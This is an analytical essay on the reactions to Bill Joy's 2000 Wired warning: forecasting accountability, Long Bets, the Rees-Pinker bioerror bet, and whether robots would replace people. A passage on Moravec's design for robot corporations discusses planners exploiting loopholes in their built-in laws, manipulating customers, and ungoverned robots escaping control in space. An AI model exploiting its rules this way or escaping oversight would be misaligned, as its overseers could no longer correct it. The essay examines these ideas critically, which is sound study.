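Kelly, who had been on the panel at Stanford in April, thought people rarely check what a technology has done against what they wanted from it. In his letter to *Wired* he proposed an "Intended Effects Impact Report" for each new technology. The report would record what the technology was expected to do in five years, ten years or a generation, and somebody would measure the results when the time came. Society would then reward the forecasting methods that had worked best and use them to judge other technologies. He admitted that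 "we'll be way off base at first", but he expected people to get much better with practice.

Golden rice, which Joy had cautiously approved of, shows how this might work. Scientists announced it in January 2000 as a way to prevent the blindness and death that a lack of vitamin A causes among poor children. Suppose its supporters had filed a report that year giving a 90 percent chance that Asian farmers would be growing it commercially by 2010, and a skeptic had put the chance at 30 percent. In 2010 no farmers were growing it commercially. Kelly didn't say how to score forecasts, but a common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0:

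- Supporters: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- Skeptic: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, so the skeptic wins easily. One accurate forecast could be luck, but scores from forecasts about many technologies would begin to show whose methods to trust.

The reasons for the failure matter as much as the score. The first version of the rice contained too little of the nutrient, and scientists announced a much richer one in 2005. Greenpeace campaigned against the crop, and regulators took years over it. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. A reviewer of the report would have to decide how far the rice had failed and how far people had stopped it. The reviewer also could not credit the rice with a fall in blindness, because health workers were also giving children vitamin A capsules.

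Kelly did not say who should write the reports, and a company would be tempted to promise whatever helped sell its product. Another of *Wired*'s correspondents, Tom Atlee of the Co-Intelligence Institute, recommended the Danish practice of asking panels of ordinary citizens to advise on a technology. Such a panel could say which effects the public wanted.

The larger gap in Kelly's system is in how it handles what Joy mostly worried about, which was unintended effects and deliberate murder. Someone engineering a plague will not report it, and the system could catch an honest mistake only after it had done its damage.

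### Long Bets

In 2002 Brand and Kelly started Long Bets, a public register of forecasts run by the Long Now Foundation. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly called it an "accountability mechanism", and it did for predictions roughly what his report was meant to do for technologies. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) introduced the project in *Wired* with seven bets and three predictions that had no challenger yet. Much of Brand's circle took part. Danny Hillis bet that the universe would eventually stop expanding. Esther Dyson bet that by 2012 two leading American newspapers would call Russia the world leader in software development, but they did not. Kurzweil bet $10,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to mistake it for a human in a text conversation.

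According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a forecast has to cover at least two years and concern something important to society or science. The forecaster pays $50 and publishes the reasons for the forecast. If someone accepts the challenge, each side puts up at least $200 (the minimum was $1,000 in 2002). The odds are always even, one side wins outright, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses. If they disagree about who won, the foundation decides.

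The system works well when the answer is easy to check. In 2011 the web developer Jeremy Keith bet Matthew Haughey that the web address of their bet would no longer work in eleven years. They set the exact day, 22 February 2022, and the sentence that had to appear on the page, and agreed that an automatic redirect to a new address would count as working (Keith and Haughey, 2011). The page was still there, so Haughey won.

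Larger questions are harder to settle, as one of Kelly's own bets showed. In 1995 he bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who called himself a neo-Luddite, $1,000 that civilization would not collapse by 2020. Sale predicted a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental problems that would make whole continents unlivable. Kelly wrote in 2002 that the bet had forced both men to refine their beliefs and that the outcome would lend credence to one man's ideology. The judge they chose, an editor who had worked with both of them, decided narrowly for Kelly, but Sale refused to accept the result.

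Kelly's favourite example was a 1980 bet in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich wagered against the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Their prices fell by almost half. Kelly thought this one bet had transformed the environmental movement by casting doubt on the idea that resources were running out. Yet economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, so the result was weak evidence, however persuasive it was.

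Long Bets also attracted few bettors. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern found only 29 bets in February 2017, after almost fifteen years. By his count, more than three times as many of the expired predictions were false as true. Forecasters were supposed to learn from this sort of record, but there was little sign that they had.

Gwern blamed the rules as well as poor maintenance. He assumed that the foundation's investments earn 3 percent a year and that the stock market earns 7 percent. Someone who is certain to win doubles the stake, so the bet is worth making for charity only if:

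2 × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup> > 1.07<sup>*t*</sup>

This holds for about 18 years. After that, even someone certain to win would do more for the charity by investing the money in shares and donating it later. The rules therefore discourage the longest bets, which are the ones Brand and Kelly built the site for.

The even odds are a bigger problem for bets on dangers like those Joy described. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic plague within twenty years has good reason to be alarmed but would be foolish to bet on it at even odds. People who made such bets anyway would usually lose, and losing would not show that they were wrong to be alarmed.

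### The bet between Rees and Pinker

One of the predictions still open to challengers in 2002 was close to Joy's main fear. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. They could include deaths and people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths. Rees reasoned much as Joy had. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he worried about "individual weirdos" as well as organized terrorists.

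According to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, nobody took the bet until 2017, when Pinker accepted it for $400. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease. He argued that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, and that extreme kinds of events that have never happened are unlikely to happen now. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that steady improvement can mislead people, because a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gains.

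Covid-19 caused more than a million casualties in well under six months. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus did leak, went through the list in the *Spectator* that December. None of the eleven had said so, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. The deadline passed without the two statements, so Pinker won under those terms.

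Neither Rees nor Pinker thought the result of their bet settled the question of origin. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who won the bet, put the probability at 0.6, so he thought he had probably been wrong. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) wrote that his "winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question" and explained that they had borrowed the test from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own bet was too vague to settle.

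This is discouraging for Kelly's proposal, which depends on people being able to find out what a technology has done. Millions of people had died and scientists all over the world had studied the virus, yet after four years the two bettors still could not establish whether biotechnology was responsible. Rees told Ridley he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

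### Brown and Duguid on what forecasters leave out

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000) answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* a month after his essay appeared. Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox and directed its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where engineers had developed much of the modern personal computer. Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, was a consultant there. They thought Joy suffered from "tunnel vision" because he saw the technology clearly but not the people around it.

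Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, quotes R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would heat and light every home. He expected a reactor the size of a typewriter to power the family car, though he thought most people would prefer a family rocket. Langer admitted that none of this worked yet but thought only "difficulties of detail" remained. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

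Brown and Duguid attribute the shortfall to protesters, worried neighbours, environmentalists, regulators and treaties. They joke that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first few were trivial. They accuse Joy of skipping steps in this way when he goes from a peptide that copies itself to a species of robots.

The example is good evidence that forecasts fail, but it mixes two kinds of failure. Public opposition and high costs helped to stop the 4,000 power plants, while the typewriter-sized reactor failed because it would have needed far too much shielding to fit in a car. Joy could accept that Langer's reactor was physically impractical and still doubt that protesters would stop an engineered virus, which a small group could make without local residents' consent.

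Genetically modified food is a better example. In the late 1990s the industry looked unstoppable. Within a few years European campaigners had put legal and political obstacles in its way, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and farmers were uprooting modified crops because they feared nobody would buy them. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn that American regulators had approved only for animals. When the corn turned up in human food, the clean-up cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Other companies could see that carelessness was expensive, and Joy hoped stricter liability would have the same effect.

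But the public does not always slow the most dangerous technology, because shoppers can refuse to buy corn but can't boycott research that isn't sold to them. Opposition held back golden rice for two decades. Meanwhile, Rees and Pinker recall, in 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous, then relaxed the ban in 2017. The next year a Canadian team reported that it had made the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that someone could make smallpox too.

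Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing replicates on its own. A new organism or machine needs a suitable environment. A virus that is too deadly, for example, kills its hosts before it can spread. People can also change the environment, as they did when they built sewers and began washing their hands. Early self-copying machines would be fragile and depend on special conditions, so their makers could control them.

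This works better for machines than for germs. A deadly virus can still spread widely if its victims pass it on before they fall ill, which is how Rees and Pinker describe the ultimate bioweapon. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it at first killed more than 99 percent of the animals it infected, yet it still spread across much of the country. Weaker strains then took over, and the rabbits survived as a species. Brown and Duguid were right that killing many individuals is far easier than killing everyone, but most people would want protection from mass death as well as from extinction.

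Brown and Duguid's forecasts about robots have dated badly. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would pose little threat until it could enter a debate or survive a committee meeting. AI systems can now debate. Brown and Duguid were too ready to assume that the lack of progress would continue, even though they had warned against assuming that progress would.

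They ended the first reply by thanking Joy. In their view, Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who thought technology would crush society, had helped to prevent these outcomes by warning people. The longer version weakens the claim about Malthus. In it, they attributed his error to better farming and smaller families, and added that his warning helped to justify harsh laws against the poor. The Y2K bug, which they mentioned only briefly, is a stronger example, because programmers responded to the warning by spending years fixing the software.

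### Time and survivable mistakes

Brand, Kelly, Brown and Duguid all relied on feedback, in which people see what a technology does and object or adapt, and its makers change course. This process takes time, and it works only if people survive the early mistakes. But Joy thought the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching", and that people might not survive even one accident with a self-copying technology.

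Delay matters most when something keeps doubling. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows about tenfold by Kelly's five-year review and about 100,000-fold by a 25-year review. In the spring of 2020, Covid cases in many countries doubled about every three days, so a government that waited ten days to respond faced roughly ten times as many cases.

Joy underestimated how much time society would have to deal with nanotechnology, but his point that some mistakes would be too deadly to learn from in time is harder to answer. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power. People could learn from them because nearly everyone survived, whereas any lesson from a plague that killed most of humanity would come too late.

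Nor can people learn much from the years in which nothing happens. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic plague at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. After ten quiet years, the evidence favours the lower figure by only:

(0.999 ÷ 0.99)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.09

One forecaster thinks the danger of a plague is ten times as great as the other does, but even a century without a plague would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.5. Kelly's reviewers therefore could not tell which forecaster to reward.

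Brand's suggestion works better here because scientists can study the danger without creating it. They are learning about mirror bacteria, without making any, by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Slowing down gives them more time for such work, but this helps only if the people building the dangerous technology slow down too.

Feedback has a better chance against the gradual dependence on machines that Kaczynski described, because that dependence would take decades to develop and people could survive most of the mistakes along the way. But they might get used to each step, as Hillis expected, and forget what they had meant to keep. Kelly's report would help by putting their original intentions in writing. For example, a hospital that adopted a diagnostic program could record which decisions its doctors intended to keep making themselves, then check ten years later whether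 they still made them.

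## Whether robots would replace people, and whether that would be bad

The question at the Stanford symposium of April 2000 was whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, a more drastic outcome than people coming to depend on machines. Some of Joy's critics answered that this would not happen, and others that it might and nobody should mind. Evidence from fossils and markets can help to show whether robots will displace people, but not whether people should welcome it. The two answers are easy to confuse because Kevin Kelly, who thought replacement would not happen, and Hans Moravec, who looked forward to it, both called robots our children.

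### Kelly's talk

In his talk at the symposium, transcribed as *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) discussed the six main words of the question one at a time, in reverse order.

He measured the time until 2100 in generations of 25 years. The first cities appeared about 10,000 years ago, so civilization is 400 generations old. People had imagined automatons for about eight generations and built electronic computers for two, and 2100 was only four generations away. In a written version, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he added that if people turned into robots by then, "civilized humans" would have had the shortest lifespan of any species in the history of life.

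Civilized humans are not a separate species, since the builders of Jericho were biologically much like the hunters who came before them. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations, and even if it died out now, it would not be the shortest-lived species. Hundreds of species of cichlid fish evolved in East Africa's Lake Victoria after it dried up and refilled about 15,000 years ago, and perhaps 200 of them vanished in the 1980s, after people had introduced the Nile perch. Kelly's figure illustrates how quickly human life has changed, but it gives no reason to expect the species to last beyond 2100.

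He predicted a "100-year identity crisis" for "humanity" as machines took up one human activity after another. By 2100, he thought, people would be amazed that anyone in 2000 had claimed to know what a human was. He thought people were "far more likely to redefine ourselves than to disappear". This answer is hard to test, because if people can redefine "human" as they like, they could count minds copied into computers as human and say that robots had replaced nobody, even though that is exactly the kind of change Joy feared.

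Kelly's main argument was that a new species rarely replaces an old one. It usually finds a niche among the existing species, which he said is why the world has about two million of them. He attributed most extinctions to comets or internal troubles rather than to rivals. He thought old technologies also tend to survive the arrival of new ones.

The history of the horse makes this less comforting. Cars and tractors did not drive horses to extinction, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Many of the remaining animals had found a new niche in sport and recreation.

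Kelly borrowed Moravec's idea that robots are the children of our minds. Parents train a child for the "inevitable letting-go", and he thought it would be cruel never to let go. He also claimed that a technology's power is proportional to its "out-of-controlness", so he took Joy's worry as a sign that the new technologies were revolutionary. He thought people should train robots to be good citizens and expect to lose control of them at times. The comparison doesn't fit his conclusion well, since children do eventually replace their parents.

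On the word "spiritual", he compared artificial intelligence to contact with extraterrestrials. He took out a pocket calculator and said that it was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, but that nobody felt threatened by it because it was so different from them. He expected people to make or discover a million or more kinds of mind, most of them just as alien. In the written version, he saw no reason to copy human intelligence, because people can already make more of it by having children.

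The calculator threatened nobody in the room because nobody there did arithmetic for a living. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations, and machines replaced them. Kelly was right that artificial minds would have a strange mix of abilities, since programs were proving difficult theorems before any robot could tidy a house. But a single language model, trained largely on human writing, can translate a contract, write software and give advice. Companies have not built a separate mind for every task, and they use these models for work they would otherwise pay people to do.

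On the word "will", Kelly asked what technology wants. He thought it wants to get smaller and faster, and he guessed that it also wants to do whatever humans do, which he called "Kelly's Law". He expected many specialized machines to divide up that work: "So we're going to have competitors - not just one, but many." He thought people would then be free to do anything they wanted. He answered the symposium's question with "no way".

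Kelly's Law undermines Kelly's own argument about niches. New species mostly avoid occupied niches, but by his account technology moves directly into every niche that people occupy. A million specialized machines, each better than people at one task, could leave people with as little to do as a single all-purpose robot would.

The economic theory of comparative advantage is a stronger version of the niche argument. It holds that people can have useful work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a person can cook two meals or write one report in an hour, while a robot can cook 50 meals or write 100 reports. The robot gives up two reports for each meal it cooks and the person gives up only half a report, so it makes sense for the person to cook. But this does not guarantee a living wage. If companies keep building robots until one costs a dollar an hour to rent, the labour in a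 robot's meal costs two cents, and the person cannot earn more than four cents an hour by cooking. People could therefore have a niche and still starve, which is roughly what Moravec expected in a completely free market.

### Moravec's marsupials

Moravec's view of nature was the opposite of Kelly's. He wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example, in the passage Joy quoted, was that mammals from the north nearly eliminated South America's marsupials. Palaeontologists had long given a similar account, but later fossil research has undermined it.

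Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, studied the sparassodonts, which were South America's top mammalian predators and close relatives of the marsupials. The largest weighed about 200 kilograms, and one had sabre teeth. The researchers used fossils to estimate how often new species of sparassodont appeared and old ones died out. About 17 million years ago, species began dying out faster than new ones appeared, and the group never recovered.

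The land bridge was complete only about three million years ago, according to *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, a 2025 survey. A few northern animals had crossed earlier, but the first known carnivore among them, a member of the raccoon family, arrived about 7.3 million years ago, when the sparassodonts had already been declining for nearly ten million years. Tarquini and colleagues found no significant link between the variety of rival predators and the rate at which sparassodont species appeared or died out, but they did find links with the variety of prey, the climate and the rise of the Andes.

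Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the South American sabre-tooth with two sabre-toothed cats of northern origin. One lived in similar climates to the South American sabre-tooth but probably never in the same places, and the other mostly lived in different climates. These findings don't support Moravec, though the evidence is weak because the study had only 20 fossil records of the South American sabre-tooth.

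He also got some of the animals wrong. South America's native deer-like animals were not marsupials, and around a hundred marsupial species, mostly opossums, live there today. One opossum species has spread north from South America as far as Canada.

The northern animals did do better overall. *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents, reports that more than half of South America's present mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 percent of North America's have southern ancestors. But newcomers can thrive without driving out the native animals, so the example now fits Kelly's view better than Moravec's.

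Neither man could settle the question with fossils, because evolution does not aim at an occupied niche, whereas a company may build a robot specifically to do a job that it now pays people to do. Moravec had a better argument, based on competition between companies. In the organism.earth transcript of his Stanford talk, he said that a company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of another. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the late 1980s, when Japanese competition was fierce: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

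### George Dyson and Gregg Easterbrook

George Dyson thought the main thing wrong with Joy's article was its title. In his letter to *Wired*, he wrote that people were "being incorporated into a machine", not replaced by machines. He thought this machine might be too large, alien and intelligent for people to understand, but that the future would "need us more than ever".

Dyson has so far been right that the machine needs people. The networks and data centres of 2026 depend on technicians, construction crews and power-station workers, partly because robots are still clumsy. But he gave no reason why this should last, and people can be needed without being in charge, like the cells in a body. He also wrote that many of the things "the Kaczynskis are afraid of have already happened", so he rejected Joy's title while conceding much of the argument about dependence.

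Easterbrook offered a different reassurance in his letter, that one species sometimes beats another "but never as a runaway", because competition from something else always brings the winner back into balance. He was defending genetically engineered crops, not robots.

Balance can return too late to save some species. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The snakes became less numerous when their prey ran short, but the birds did not come back. Easterbrook also allowed one possible exception to his rule, human intellect. By one estimate, people and their livestock now make up about 96 percent of the weight of all mammals on Earth. A robot that could outthink people would fall under the same exception.

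### Robots as successors

Moravec wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, that robots would displace people from essential roles and could "rather quickly" displace them from existence. This alarmed him less than it did others because he considered the robots our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

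Moravec had made the same case in *Mind Children* (1988), where he argued that humans already depend on culture as well as genes, and that robots able to carry on the culture, including building more robots, would leave our DNA "out of a job". Someone who cares most about knowledge and art, and little about who produces them, might find this acceptable.

Robots replacing people would differ in some large ways from children succeeding their parents. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and their children do not normally cause their deaths. Humanity has no such fixed lifespan, so if robots priced people out of food and land, they would end something that could have continued. Parents also usually choose to have children, while a few companies could create humanity's successors without asking anyone else.

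Moravec was also inconsistent about the family relationship. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he proposed keeping the robots on Earth in "disenfranchised bondage" and designing them to enjoy it. Companies run entirely by robots would pay taxes, and governments would use the money to lower the retirement age "towards birth", until nearly everyone lived on a pension. People would retire comfortably, but in his synopsis he expected them to fade away in the end.

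It also matters whether the successors would experience anything. The philosopher John Searle's view that robots could not be conscious was little comfort to Joy, but it is a serious objection to Moravec. If Searle was right, robots could continue human science and art with nobody to enjoy it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around whatever deserves respect and rights. He left computers outside his own circle and admitted that this was ultimately a matter of faith. Moravec could not prove that robots would be conscious either, and if he was wrong, people would have given up their place to machines that experience nothing.

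Hillis's view was milder. His remark to Joy that people would get used to the changes was about Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots, not about people being unable to afford food. In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, Hillis (1996) had called it "haughty" to think that humans are the end product of evolution. He compared people to the single-celled organisms that were forming the first many-celled ones, unable to understand what they were creating, and found the prospect "both frightening and exciting".

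His prediction is plausible. People have become used to pacemakers, artificial hips and test-tube babies, and in most cases they were right to. But people can get used to bad things too, so adapting to a change doesn't show that it was good. Chuck Densinger, a systems manager at the retailer Target, complained in *Wired* that humans "too quickly adapt to and adopt the bizarre and consider it normal".

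Gregory Stock was blunter than Hillis. He wrote that if machines one day transcended people, "so be it", and that no policy could hold back evolution. He told Joy that his grandchildren, "whoever or whatever they are", would probably think the future was fine. But an outcome that nobody could prevent could still be bad. The grandchildren's approval would also count for little, because if robots had replaced people, those with the most reason to object would no longer exist.

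### Whether an uploaded person would be human

Joy doubted that anyone could survive the merger Hillis was ready for. If people downloaded themselves into their technology, he asked, what were the chances that "we will thereafter be ourselves or even human?" He thought a robot's existence would not resemble a human one in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

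Joy gave little argument for this, and his question has two parts, since a copy might be human without being the same person. Toth-Fejel replied that an atom-for-atom copy of someone would be as human as a clone or a baby conceived by in vitro fertilization. That seems right, but such a copy would have a body of flesh, so we can't infer much from it about a mind running on silicon. The reply also doesn't show that the original person would survive, because if the copy and the original stood side by side, killing the original would still kill someone.

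Gradual change makes the problem harder for Joy. Moravec had speculated about replacing every part of a person's body and brain with something artificial. If surgeons did this one brain cell at a time, over years, and the patient's memories and character stayed the same throughout, it would be hard to say at which operation the patient died. Hillis used the word "gradually" to reassure, but it works better as an argument that small steps might preserve a person where sudden copying would not. Christopher Arlaud, a technology writer in Copenhagen, asked in *Wired*, "Should the chrysalis fear the butterfly?" The chrysalis has nothing to fear because it and the butterfly are the same animal, but Joy's objection was that a person and a robot might not be the same being.

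Someone can remain the same person and still stop living a human life. A mind that never ages, can make copies of itself and can edit its own desires would have little use for much of what people now care about, including raising children and looking after the old. Joy wrote that immortality was not the only possible utopia, and he preferred one founded on altruism.

Moravec partly agreed with him. In *The Age of Robots*, he suggested that people could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits, but that anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth. He called these people "Exes", short for ex-humans. They would get enough money to set up a home in space, and voters might let a copy of them stay behind. This is a better proposal than asking everyone to step aside, because people could choose for themselves, but it would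 still leave those who stayed at the mercy of whatever the Exes became.

### How to raise a robot

Kelly's and Moravec's arguments both depended on robots having good values. Kelly wanted people to instil values in them so that they could "make responsible decisions when we let them go", but he did not say how. The impact reports he later proposed in *Wired* might reveal that a robot had turned out badly, but they could not give it good values. Parents have a great advantage over robot makers because a child is born with the beginnings of affection and sympathy, while a robot has only what its makers manage to put in. Instilling values in AI later became a research field.

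Kelly also saw "no reason why robots would not find humans just as valuable" as humans find other creatures. How humans have treated other creatures is not very encouraging. People value mountain gorillas enough to have raised their number from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, but the gorillas live in a few protected forests, and people decide how large those forests are. According to The Futurist (1999), Moravec thought people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets.

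Moravec, who was much more willing to see humanity disappear, had given more thought to controlling robots. In his 1993 design, a powerful reasoning program would plan a robot corporation's actions, and much simpler modules would judge how desirable the outcomes were. People would build corporate law and human rights into these modules and weight each rule to settle conflicts. Such corporations would have no desire to cheat, but they might still find "creative interpretations" of the laws, so he allowed for a period of tuning. Other built-in rules would limit collusion and require law-abiding corporations to act together against any that went wrong.

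The tuning is the weak point, because a planner that searches for the highest-scoring outcome will also find outcomes that score well for the wrong reasons, and a cleverer planner will find more of them. People would have to notice loopholes found by machines smarter than themselves. Moravec also expected the corporations to study their customers' psychology and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers", and those customers would also be the voters who wrote the corporations' laws.

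He expected the laws to become ineffective in space, where companies would move their most dangerous research. The laws would rarely apply to a division whose parent company had failed, and the division would go on redesigning itself without any voters to direct it. In a prediction collected by Elon University, he called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and warned that it would become a big problem for the retired humans on Earth. He proposed extending the policing rules so that the tame robots would defend the planet against the wild ones.

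## How opinion divided within the techno-culture

Joy's best-known critics were much more hostile to him than the readers whose letters *Wired* printed. Hal Finney had expected those readers to "rake Joy over the coals", as the Extropians had done on their own mailing list. In *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he told the list he was disappointed that most of the 85 letters were favourable.

### The letters in Wired

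Sorting the letters shows that Finney was roughly right. Here a letter counts as supportive if it welcomes Joy's warning without a serious objection, and as opposed if it mainly rejects his argument or his remedy. Every other letter, including a few jokes, counts as mixed.

| Group | Letters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 42 | 49% |
| Mixed or neither | 24 | 28% |
| Opposed | 19 | 22% |

Some letters could go in a different group. Jennifer Pournelle, for example, wanted people to hear Joy's warning but thought his apocalypse was a very long way off. Supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one, though, so moving a few letters would still leave more supporters than opponents.

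The counts are a poor guide to what the whole readership thought, let alone the technology industry. The magazine's editors chose which letters to print and called the result a "sampling". They had put Joy's essay on the cover, and they introduced the letters by praising the debate it had started. People who write to magazines also tend to feel strongly.

Most of the supporters liked the warning but said little about the remedy. Only two of the 42 mentioned relinquishment by name. Charles Hoffacker, an Episcopal priest in Michigan, agreed with Joy that it was the only realistic choice. Patrick Hassett, a planner for the city of Pittsburgh, wanted to combine it with physical containment and defensive technology. Two others gave examples of people who had refused a technology. Robert Baker of *The Village Voice* admired the Amish, and the mathematician David Isles recalled that Norbert Wiener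 refused to help Boeing with missiles in 1947.

The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of Joy's public confession and compared him to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He thought Joy had done better than Oppenheimer by having his crisis before the explosion, because "clearly you should always have the moral crisis first." Tim O'Reilly, who published computer books, wished that politicians would be as moved by Joy as Edmund Burke was when he said he had heard an angel speak, but neither O'Reilly nor Sterling said which research should stop.

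Scott McNealy, Joy's boss at Sun, was more guarded. He praised Joy's record of prediction and wrote that "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking" about the issues, which supported Joy but committed Sun to nothing. Greg Weller, a web developer at an Ohio library, noticed that in an advertisement in the same issue as Joy's essay, Sun had told anyone who did not take part to "have the good sense to get out of the way". Weller suggested that Joy take the advice.

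Bob Metcalfe was among the opponents. He thought new technology already faced plenty of checks. Richard Wallace, who wrote the chatbot Alice, complained that most people in robotics and AI were "barely scratching out a living" and did not need regulation or publicity that would frighten investors. He was right that start-ups like his were no danger in 2000, but that is little guide to what their successors might build. His worry about investors also supports Joy's remark that nobody profits from publicizing the dangers.

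Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of the software company Novell and later of Google, had mixed views. He expected a better-educated world with a falling population to make governments more peaceful, and thought they might then "effectively" ban the things Joy feared. He assumed the population would be declining by 2050, but the United Nations now expects it to grow until the 2080s. Schmidt has since become less hopeful about governments. In March 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter a race to superintelligence.

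Kurzweil, Brand, Kelly and Freeman Dyson all wrote letters as well as longer replies, and none of their letters supported Joy. Schoolchildren in Piacenza thanked him for warning them, but the people who knew most about the subject, or had the most invested in it, were harder to persuade.

In the five days after the magazine went on sale, Joy appeared on NPR, CNN, *Good Morning America* and several other programmes, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*. Yet in April 2001 he complained that the high-tech world had barely responded. If he meant that companies had not changed what they were doing, nothing in the letters contradicts him.

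### Laughter at Stanford

The audience at the Stanford symposium was less sympathetic to Joy than *Wired*'s correspondents were. An attendee's report on the Ceptual Institute's website, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, estimates that 700 to 800 people came. When Merkle described a future in which every home had a machine that could make whatever its owner wanted, the crowd liked the idea so much that Joy's objections became a "relative nuisance".

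Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read aloud a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed, including the report's writer, who could see that Joy was hurt. The joke exaggerated Joy's position, since he had never proposed giving up computers. But it had a point, because Joy had written that he might be helping to build the tools that would replace humanity and had then kept working for Sun.

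Less than half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that racing ahead with every kind of research was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The writer thought he was sincere but called the concession "a little late in the day". Although the audience had enjoyed laughing at Joy, many wanted to hear more, and people crowded around him in the hallway for most of an hour after the session.

### Four separate disagreements

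The participants disagreed about at least four questions, and a person's answer to one was a poor predictor of their answers to the others. The table lists the positions they took in this debate.

| | Were the dangers real? | Who should control them? | Should knowledge stay open? | Does it matter whether humans continue as they are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Yes | Scientists, companies and international inspectors | Not all of it | Yes |
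| Kurzweil | Yes | Researchers, regulators and police | Mostly, but not the 1918 flu genome | No, people can merge with machines |
| Freeman Dyson | Yes in biology; he doubted nanorobots | Biologists | Yes, apart from a few experiments | Not discussed |
| Brand | Possibly | Customers and voters | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Kelly | Mostly not | Anyone who compares a technology's effects with its aims | Yes | No, people will redefine themselves |
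| Brown and Duguid | Exaggerated | Protesters, courts and regulators | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| More | Yes for nanotechnology and AI, no for genetics | Individuals and open societies | Yes | No |
| Moravec | Yes | Governments, by taxing robot companies and making laws for them | Yes | No |

Opinion divided over whether the dangers were real, whether governments should step in, whether knowledge should be restricted and whether humans should stay as they are. Joy answered yes to all four questions and Kelly came close to answering no to all four, but everyone else gave a mix of answers. Moravec looked forward to robots taking over, but he also wanted governments to control them tightly. Brown and Duguid were much less worried than More, yet they thought well of the regulators he distrusted.

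Colleagues disagreed too. Brown, the head of Xerox PARC, argued that society would cope, but Rich Gold, who managed a research group there, wrote to *Wired* that genetic engineering should be treated as about as dangerous as plutonium. Gold was much less worried about robots, and he thought nanotechnology was 30 to 50 years away. Jim Gray, a senior researcher at Microsoft, was more pessimistic than Joy about controlling technology and gave no support to Joy's plan. He thought technology would spread whatever anyone did, and that this might be a problem with no solution.

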